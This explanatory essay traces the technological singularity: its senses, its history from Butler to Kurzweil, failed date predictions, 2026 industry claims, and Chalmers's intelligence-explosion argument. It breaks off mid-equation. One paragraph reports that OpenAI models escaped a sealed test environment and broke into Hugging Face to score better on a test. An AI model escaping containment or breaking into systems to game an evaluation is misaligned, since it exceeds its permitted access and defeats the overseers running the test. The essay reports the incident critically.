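# The technological singularity: the idea, its promised benefits, and the fear that it would end human moral life

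## What is the technological singularity?

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond what present models can predict. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had coined the term ten years earlier, described it in *Technological Singularity* (1993) as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". A model here is anything people use to predict the future from the past, such as a population forecast, a pension plan or a historian's sense of how long revolutions take. These models all assume that humans do the inventing and deciding, and nobody knows which of them would still hold if that were no longer true.

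Vinge argued by comparison with evolution. An animal species solves a new problem about as fast as natural selection can weed out the variants that fail. People can test ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such tests at far higher speeds would take the world as far beyond the human past as people are beyond the lower animals. The new intelligence could be a computer program, but he also allowed for computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology.

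For Vinge, the singularity required greater-than-human intelligence. Without it, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In a talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) still said the essential change was creativity and intellect surpassing those of present-day humans. *Singularity* quotes his reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which he treated a near-vertical rise in progress as merely a plausible side effect of superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

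### Senses and schools

Other writers use the word to mean other things. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings and thought it unfortunate that there were so many. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity stops having a finite value, and a finite-time singularity is a curve that rises past every finite value before a definite date. Only one of Sandberg's nine meanings, "infinite progress", requires a singularity of this kind, and few if any writers find it plausible. But because of the name, many readers assume that the technological singularity must be a mathematical one, and dismiss it as physically impossible.

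In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of the term. In the loose sense, a singularity is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, it is an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly because each generation of machines designs a better one. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence both go to infinity.

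Chalmers illustrates the strict sense with an example. Suppose that machines as capable as people design computer chips, and that every two years of their working time doubles the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After *n* doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, which is always less than four. This is a speed explosion, a rapid rise in machine speed that occurs because faster machines design the next machines sooner. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, then after ten generations the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, and 3.996 years have passed. Both speed and intelligence exceed any given number before the end of the fourth year.

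Chalmers grants that the last step is physically impossible, since finite energy would stop the series at some point, but that point may be far above human ability. The example also combines two processes that can occur separately, growth in speed and growth in intelligence. Machines might become faster without becoming more intelligent. Vinge illustrated how little this might achieve by imagining a dog's mind run at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight.

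Before Chalmers distinguished senses of the word, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had grouped the people who use it into three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School and leading advocate | Core claim | Strong claim | Nearest sense in Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which allow fairly precise dates | Loose, for its rapid change |
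| Event horizon (Vernor Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about it | Loose, for its unpredictability |
| Intelligence explosion (I. J. Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves, or their successors, smarter still | Each improvement sets off on average more than one other of similar size, up to the limits of physics | Core |

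The schools match the senses only roughly. Vinge's school requires superhuman minds, which the loose sense does not. No school matches the strict sense, because even the boldest version of the intelligence explosion stops at physical limits.

Yudkowsky's main observation was that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any such forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, and assuming that the old pace continues also contradicts the strong explosion claim that progress would speed up once the designers were no longer human. Popular accounts often mix the schools anyway. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes Kurzweil's definition from a 2005 book.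 He describes a period, rather than a point, in which change becomes so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, including the concepts that give life its meaning.

### AI, AI+ and AI++

"Smarter than human" is vague, since humans differ in intelligence. Chalmers replaces it with three levels. *AI* is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is narrower than the everyday meaning that includes spam filters. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, which Chalmers equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by what a system does, so whether a machine understands or feels anything does not affect its level. An increase in speed alone does not count as an increase in intelligence.

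The step from AI to AI+ is larger than it looks, because it covers the full range of intelligence from an ordinary person to the cleverest who ever lived. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the step from AI+ to AI++ and needs separate treatment.

Ranking minds on a ladder also requires intelligence to be a single quantity, but an AI system can be better than people at one task and worse at another, which leaves it with no single place in the ranking. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reported two results from the same spring. On an internal test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI sped up a training program 52-fold on average, while a human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. On a different test, which asked models to fine-tune other models,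 the best systems reached about half the human score.

Chalmers anticipated the difficulty and replied that the argument can do without "intelligence", as long as some capacity, such as programming skill, helps those who have it build systems that have more of it. The question is then which other capacities increase along with that one. Chalmers thought a link to scientific ability more plausible than a link to happiness, and expected some measures of intelligence to correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom.

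### Four thresholds

People who say that the singularity has come, or never will, have some threshold in mind. It may be a level of ability, such as AI+ or superintelligence, or a self-sustaining feedback loop in which each improvement brings on the next. It may be a limit of human prediction. Or it may be a point past which human morality no longer governs events. People still call things right and wrong, and pass laws and refuse orders accordingly, but this makes little difference to what happens.

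The world could cross any one of these without the others. In Sandberg's simplest model, machines gain great ability without any feedback. Human intelligence stays at a constant level *X*, while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, *a* + *bt*. The machines overtake people at time (*X* − *a*)/*b* without any acceleration. Observers may still be shocked, because they hardly notice differences among machines far below their own level. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain, could have a similar result. Chalmers points out that it might yield AI without yielding AI+, since a more faithful copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one.

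Feedback does not require great ability. A program far below the human level might be able to improve itself, though Chalmers doubts that this is easy. Feedback can also be partial. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology and chip production respectively. The software loop will probably be the first to run without people, and the chip production loop the last. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, could therefore be well under way in software while people are still building the chip factories.

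Yudkowsky illustrates the event-horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose moves one could predict only by playing as well as it did. That is true, but a spectator who cannot predict the next move may still safely predict who will win. Superhuman ability therefore makes some things about the future unpredictable, but not everything. Prediction can also fail without superhuman machines. One of Sandberg's nine meanings is a "complexity disaster", in which a society gains from growing interconnection but becomes steadily less stable, until a crisis changes how the whole system behaves.

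Human morality could stop governing events even if machines stayed quite stupid. A bank that lets a crude program refuse loans without appeal has already removed a small part of life from moral judgement, and a society could do the same on a large scale. Conversely, a superintelligence might leave human morality in charge. I. J. Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, called the first such machine the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge saw no hope of meeting that condition. Their disagreement makes sense only if the threshold at which machines surpass human ability is separate from the threshold at which human morality stops governing events.

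In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", and news reports explained the word differently. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took it to mean that AI had become able to improve itself. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) defined it as the point where progress outruns people's power to predict or control it, and warned readers not to infer that OpenAI had built an endlessly self-improving system. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman himself described an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which puts his remark closest to the school of accelerating change.

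"The singularity is here", Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) gives the reason as AI having begun to contribute to research that produces new knowledge. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) explained the term as AI development outpacing human control. Yet Clark also judged that the technology remains under human control, according to *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24. In May, The Decoder reported, Clark had put the chance of an AI training a more powerful successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at about 60%. One can therefore hold, without contradiction, that the singularity has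 begun even though AI still needs people to train its successors and remains under human control.

### Moral life, social life and how they could end

The philosopher David Thorstad describes a singularity as a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents. They risk losing other things besides their lives.

Moral life is the practice of judging, choosing, promising, blaming and forgiving among agents who are accountable to one another. A borrower who promises to repay a loan takes part in moral life, and so does a lender who is angry at not being repaid and later forgives the borrower. Social life consists of the families, workplaces, communities and institutions through which people depend on one another. The two overlap but are not the same. A hermit can have moral scruples while living apart from other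 people, and an office can run smoothly even if nobody in it takes responsibility for anything.

Virtue and conscience belong to individual people. A virtue is a settled disposition to act well, acquired by practice. Honest people tell the truth even when a lie would be easier, and practice has made this natural to them. Conscience is a person's own judgement of whether their actions are right or wrong, together with a sense of being answerable for them, and it can trouble them even when no one else has accused them.

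Moral and social life could end in four ways:

1. Extinction: people die out, and all their practices and institutions end with them.
2. Loss of control over events: people survive and go on judging, but the economy, culture and state cease to need their participation and no longer respond to what they decide, an outcome that some writers call gradual disempowerment when it comes by small steps.
3. Moral concepts that no longer fit: minds come to differ so much from present human ones, for instance because they can copy themselves or merge, that words such as "promise", "blame" and (as Vinge suspected) "good" and "evil" lose their hold.
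4. Decay through disuse: machines take over the occasions for judging and acting well, and people who no longer practise lose the ability, a loss that goes by the name of moral deskilling.

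## Where did the idea come from?

The fear that machines will displace people is a century older than the argument for an intelligence explosion. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines". It applied the theory in *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to clocks and steam engines. Butler wrote that people breed machines much as they breed cattle, that machines improve far faster than any animal, and that in time they would rule the people who looked after them. He was half joking. His satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that had destroyed its machines for fear that they would take over.

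In Butler's account, people still breed the machines. The mathematician Alan Turing gave people no such role in a 1951 lecture in Manchester. He expected thinking machines to surpass people before long, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*. He gave no date and did not suggest that the machines would design better machines.

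The idea had already appeared in John Campbell's science-fiction story "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which humans under attack from aliens design systems that design ever smarter systems, until the last of them can win the war. Chalmers picked out this story in a 2012 reply to his critics because most science fiction about superhuman minds doesn't show systems designing smarter ones. He noted that even Vinge's fiction has less of this than one might expect.

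### Acceleration, and a date for infinity

The belief that history was speeding up had a separate origin. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams. Extrapolating from the rate at which coal extraction had doubled, Adams announced a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in 1904. He later extended it to thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

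The word "singularity" came from a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, who had died the year before, Ulam recalled their talking about ever faster technical progress. It seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Writers on the subject often cite this as the idea's founding statement. But Vinge (1993) pointed out in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds.

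Two years after Ulam's tribute the word appeared in its mathematical sense, in a paper about population. Biologists usually assume that growth per head falls as numbers rise, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, supposed that people are different. They communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive, and growth per head may rise with numbers. If *N* is the population and *a* and *k* are constants, this gives

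d*N*/d*t* = *a* · *N*^(1 + 1/*k*), with the solution *N* = *K*/(*T* − *t*)^*k*.

Fitting the solution to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave *K* = 179 billion, *k* = 0.99 and *T* = 2026.87. Because *k* is close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before *T*. The solution therefore reaches infinity at *T*, a finite-time singularity like the one in Chalmers's example of the chip designers. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it stays finite at every date.

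*T* falls on Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That date was also von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020), which describes the formula as tongue-in-cheek and von Foerster as a former amateur magician. The 1960 paper jokes repeatedly, saying that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "be squeezed to death". Its practical proposal was serious enough: to hold the population steady, people would have to roughly halve the birth rate. The press picked up the date within about two weeks, for example in Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

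The date has now passed. At the start of 2026, the fitted curve gave a world population of about 205 billion, but the real figure was a little over eight billion. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was ahead of the curve. By then, however, the formula required growth of about 3% a year, and the real rate was about half that. The formula had matched two thousand years of data, but it depended on a feedback loop in which better technology led to more people, who then invented more things. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the breakdown of this loop to the 1960s, when population growth began to slow and better technology stopped producing ever more people.

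Alexander suggests that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers. A month before von Foerster's date, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise observed that hyperbolic growth is back "as a hypothesis about software".

### A machine that designs machines

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, proposed the mechanism of the intelligence explosion in 1965, when he observed that designing machines is intellectual work. He thought it more likely than not that within the twentieth century someone would build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far outdoes people at all intellectual work.

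Good also expressed a hope that most later writers dropped. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." This is true only if people face some danger that they cannot handle with their own intelligence, and if the machine would help them. Good addressed the second condition only with his proviso that the machine be docile. He guessed well about the engineering. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles later, machine-designed ones would use.

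Good later changed his mind about survival. In autobiographical notes from 1998, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he explained that he had written the sentence during the Cold War and now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines. He kept his argument that machines could design better machines, but he had lost confidence in the people who would build them.

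In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the feedback in equations that included an "infinity point", at which machine ability would grow beyond any limit. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain and asked when computers would match it. He also expressed a hope quite unlike Good's, that people might welcome intelligent machines as their descendants or move their own minds into them.

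The comparison between computers and brains was much less exact than it looked. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

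### Vinge's deadline

Vinge combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine in a short article for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Fisher and Severini call the article the first published statement that the singularity was inevitable. Vinge was more certain that it would happen than of what would cause it, and wrote that the process could not yet be predicted but that this did not matter.

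Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge did not want to make another prediction whose date kept moving later.

Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. There would be some very powerful computers, but nothing would "wake up", and people would probably remember the period as a golden age. Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but total computing power kept growing as manufacturers put more processors side by side. He also listed signs to expect if he was right, including automation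 reaching increasingly high-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace within months.

Vinge also argued in the 1993 paper that work would continue even if every government feared the outcome, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets it first. Fisher and Severini treat this as a separate mechanism, a "competition explosion" alongside the intelligence and speed explosions. But it is a claim about how states and companies behave, so evidence about computers cannot establish it. Vinge himself left some room for choice when he said that people were free to set the initial conditions, as a small thing can start an avalanche.

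Along with the deadline, Vinge offered a darker view of what would follow. He thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his own idea. An ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins. Vinge thought humans might go extinct, and that this was perhaps not the worst outcome. He imagined minds equal to human ones serving as components of larger minds, with some of these components so single-minded that in our time they would be in a mental hospital.

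### Enthusiasts, an alarm and the philosophers

In 1996, as a teenager, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an online essay in which he said he expected the singularity by 2021 and urged people to bring it about. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first meant to build a superintelligence. Within a few years he had decided that a superintelligence would be dangerous unless its makers took great care over its goals, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to that problem.

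Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published the best-known warning of the period, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired* in April 2000. A conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil had prompted it. Joy worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots, because all three might produce things that copy themselves. He argued that a bomb explodes only once, but a self-copying machine or organism can spread without further help. He added that making one would not require the rare materials and large installations that nuclear weapons do, and that knowledge alone might be enough.

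Joy wanted people to give up some lines of research altogether, which Vinge had said they would never do. As a precedent, Joy cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. That decision is a counterexample to the view that nobody ever renounces an advantage, but it is a weaker precedent than Joy needed. The United States judged that it had little use for those weapons, and it could keep the medical research. A country that gave up AI would lose a great deal of ordinary economic value along with the danger.

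Kurzweil answered such fears with a theory of history. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he conceded that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. But he argued that new technologies take over from old ones, forming an increasingly steep "cascade of S-curves" that adds up to steady exponential growth. Fisher and Severini show that he extended this "Law of Accelerating Returns" back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to a universe saturated with intelligence. Some critics consider that a religious doctrine. A simpler objection is that nothing guarantees a new technology will take over when an old one levels off. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) later shaped much of the debate about AI risk, thought a future of this kind likely, but only if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

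Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people with machines around 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His contribution to the idea was mostly hope, since in his account people become part of the superior intelligence instead of having to face it.

The Singularity Institute ran a series of public conferences, the Singularity Summits, from 2006 to 2012, and Chalmers spoke at the one in 2009. Until then academics had mostly left the subject to internet forums and popular books. Chalmers had thought about an intelligence explosion since he was a student in the early 1990s, and had come across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), the preface to a journal symposium on Chalmers's 2010 article, credits him with the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject. Chalmers did not claim a new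 mechanism. He set out the argument as separate premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He also allowed centuries for superintelligence to arrive, whereas Vinge had allowed decades.

Twenty-six commentaries followed. By Chalmers's rough count, four endorsed the claim that a singularity was likely, about eleven leaned that way or were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven firmly rejected it. The contributors were invited or volunteered, so these numbers do not measure expert opinion. Only three of the seven firm sceptics engaged with the argument in detail. One of them, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, also thought the discussion a distraction from environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers replied that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it,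 and would leave millions free to work on the environment.

### The record of predicted dates

| Who, and when | Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Technical progress becomes a straight line to infinity | 2025 at the latest | Wrong |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years | Wrong: a little over eight billion people, and slowing growth |
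| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Wrong |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers as powerful as a human brain | About 2002 to 2032, counting from the 1992 workshop | Supercomputers passed his figure for the brain in the early 2000s, but the figure itself remains uncertain |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996 | The singularity | 2021 | Wrong |
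| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | People merge with machines | 2045 | Open |

Every prediction whose date has passed was wrong except Moravec's, which concerned only hardware. These failures are a reason to distrust exact years, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the event will come, because the forecasters were not all predicting the same thing. Adams and von Foerster extended a curve to infinity, which no physical quantity can reach, while Vinge and Kurzweil predicted abilities that a machine might well have.

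Their predicted dates also look less fanciful than they once did. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's model Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The period Vinge predicted has four years left, but machines' abilities are so uneven that it will be hard to agree on whether he was right.

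### Has it begun?

Since 2025 the heads of several AI companies have gone from predicting the singularity to announcing it. The psychologist Gary Marcus objects that none of them has defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he goes through the usual definitions and finds that current AI meets none of them. The executives' individual statements differ more than this summary suggests.

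In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In physics, nothing that crosses an event horizon can return or send a signal back. Vinge's school uses the image for a future that people cannot foresee. Altman nevertheless predicted systems with novel insights in 2026, perhaps useful robots in 2027, and people in the 2030s who still love their families and swim in lakes. He described progress as one smooth exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is true at every point on an exponential, which multiplies by the same factor in each decade, so Henry Adams could have said it in 1904. Altman's statement is therefore true if it refers to accelerating change, but accelerating change in this sense has no event horizon.

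In the same essay, Altman made a more informative claim, that AI tools were helping researchers build better AI. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". His claim describes partial feedback, with people still involved, and can be true without a superhuman machine.

Sam Altman's remark in July 2026 that the singularity had begun came days after OpenAI disclosed an accident. During an internal security test, two of its models had escaped a sealed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to do better on the test. To some people this looked like the singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who disagreed because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them, they had set no goals of their own, and OpenAI could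 still shut them down.

The business scholars Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter judge Altman's statement by Vinge's sense of "singularity". In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), they argue that a language model cannot make itself smarter, because its internal settings stay fixed while it runs. The model that broke into Hugging Face, for example, was unchanged afterwards. But Good and Vinge never required a machine to rewrite itself as it worked; designing a better successor would be enough. Riemer and Peter's stronger objection is that people still start and direct the training of each successor. Axios similarly reported in August that humans choose the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing. Altman's statement was therefore premature in the core sense of the word, although parts of the self-improvement loop were running.

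Elon Musk has used the term in several senses. On 7 January 2026, as his company xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, LaPresse (2026) quoted him as saying that "we have entered the technological singularity", a point of no return at which AI surpasses human intelligence. That claim requires both AI+ and irreversibility, and the rapid growth he offered as evidence establishes neither. At the end of the month, after AI agents had begun posting to one another on a social network called Moltbook, he wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity", as Fortune (2026) reported in February. He added that humanity uses less than a billionth of the Sun's power, a measure by which almost all progress is still to come. His own forecasts also give some reason for caution. According to Electrek (2026), he predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI at the human level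 across most tasks, would arrive by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose a milder image. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he told a Google conference in May 2026. Asked what he meant, he said he took the word to mean "the era that we're in", according to Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. The two remarks fit together badly. If the word means the present era, the singularity is here by definition, but the image implies that something much larger lies ahead. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him turning the image into a forecast in June, when he said that in ten years people will realise they were standing in the foothills in 2026. The forecast is a better claim than the definition because it could turn out false, although nobody can check it before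 2036.

The term also has an economic sense, in which growth accelerates sharply. In September, Fortune (2026) described a test for this proposed by the economist Basil Halperin. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. If investors expected growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI data centres, but they remain far below that level. The test measures what investors expect, not what machines can do, and investors may be slow to adjust their expectations. Still, it is evidence against the claim that the economy has already changed beyond recognition.

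Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the executive most often cited on the other side. TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*, from early 2026, quotes him as saying, "god AI just doesn't exist". He meant a single system that fully understands human language, molecules, proteins and physics, and he saw no researcher with a reasonable chance of building one. Financial Express' *'Scaring people is unnecessary'* reports that in September he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at zero. Huang thus rejects the claims that superintelligence is near and that extinction will come by 2030, but his position is compatible with accelerating change and even with feedback in AI research.

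Huang still thinks that something significant has happened. That same month he published a post that people shared as a description of the training of the first AGI, though The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI, which had built the model, had not called it AGI. Huang's position is consistent on Chalmers's scale, because a system can reach the human level and still be far below AI++.

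## Could machine intelligence run away?

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one that outdoes people at all intellectual work, would set off an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

Chalmers supplies a missing step in the argument, from a machine that outdoes human designers to one that can improve on itself. If people built the machine, then it lies within the range of what human designers can build. A better designer can go beyond that range, so it can build something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, since each is more capable than its designer.

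Good's argument implies an endless series of improvements but does not establish how large they are. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, the next gain is 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it, but none exceeds the first by more than about 21%. The argument leads to an explosion only if the gains do not shrink in this way.

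### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers restated the argument using his three levels of machine intelligence: AI (at least average human level), AI+ (beyond the most intelligent human) and AI++ (superintelligence).

1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater stops them.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.

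It follows that AI++ will come unless a defeater prevents it. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument can succeed even if nothing happens suddenly.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, as when people or machines don't want to build a successor, or somebody prevents them. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, his conclusion that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters would be true by definition. An inability to design a better system would make one of the premises false rather than count as a defeater.

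Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have foresight should be able to do it faster. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus had argued that no ordinary computer program could do what the brain does. Chalmers replies that the premise requires only some artificial system that works by whatever physical processes the brain uses, not an ordinary program. An opponent could still say that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

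The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning is extendible because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Since current AI comes from machine learning, this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010. Anyone who rejects it would have to hold that human intelligence is close to a maximum, or that people can build minds as intelligent as their own but no more intelligent.

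Good's argument depends most on its third premise. If every generation is more intelligent than its maker by at least some fixed ratio, then enough generations will reach any level. The process need not go on for ever to produce superintelligence. If superintelligence meant a hundred times human intelligence on some suitable scale, gains of 10% per generation would get there in 49 generations. But the ratio stays fixed only if an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

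Chalmers expected motivational defeaters to be the most likely obstacle, but he also reported a reason to doubt that they would last. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not block research on machine intelligence, because a foreign power might then develop it first.

### The proportionality thesis and Thorstad's objections

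Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Alan Turing and the average person. Turing was a somewhat better designer, yet he designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The example shows that talent made a large difference at one favourable moment, when the theory was ready and nobody had built such a machine. Somebody as gifted as Turing who joined a chip company today would be one of thousands of engineers working on the next small step. As a fallback, Chalmers argues that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

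David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the hypothesis rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He held that sustained acceleration over many generations is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and that several general facts about research count against it.

One of these facts is that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have calculated that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This refutes the idea that steady progress takes a constant amount of research effort, but it does not settle whether a feedback loop would die out. Over the same four decades or so, the number of components on a chip rose more than a millionfold. If chips could do the research themselves, a millionfold gain in output would easily outweigh an 18-fold increase in the effort required. Whether the loop would die out depends on whether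 output or required effort grows faster, which one can measure.

Thorstad also pointed out that performance grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power has grown exponentially, while playing strength at chess and Go has risen in roughly a straight line. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this contrast depends on the scale. Researchers usually measure chess programs by Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. A program whose rating rises in a straight line is improving exponentially when measured by those odds. Neither scale is the correct one, so the straight line is not evidence of diminishing returns. But this also weakens the case for an intelligence explosion, because an "exponential" rise in intelligence may equally be a product of the chosen scale. Chalmers had conceded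 that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails.

Physical limits are a weaker objection. They rule out infinite growth, which almost nobody expects, and it would be surprising if evolution had brought human intelligence close to them. Ord adds that an intelligence explosion could stall long before it reached those limits. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach their own limits first, or training data might run out. People who picture an explosion producing an all-knowing mind assume that none of these would stop it.

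Thorstad's remaining objection is that research has bottlenecks. If research has ten essential parts and machines speed up nine of them, the tenth soon limits how fast research can go. This seems to be his best objection, because the reply depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining parts, and nobody has good data on that.

### The mathematics of feedback

Let *A* stand for the capability of AI systems and suppose that the better they are, the faster they improve. A standard way to write this is

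d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*r*,

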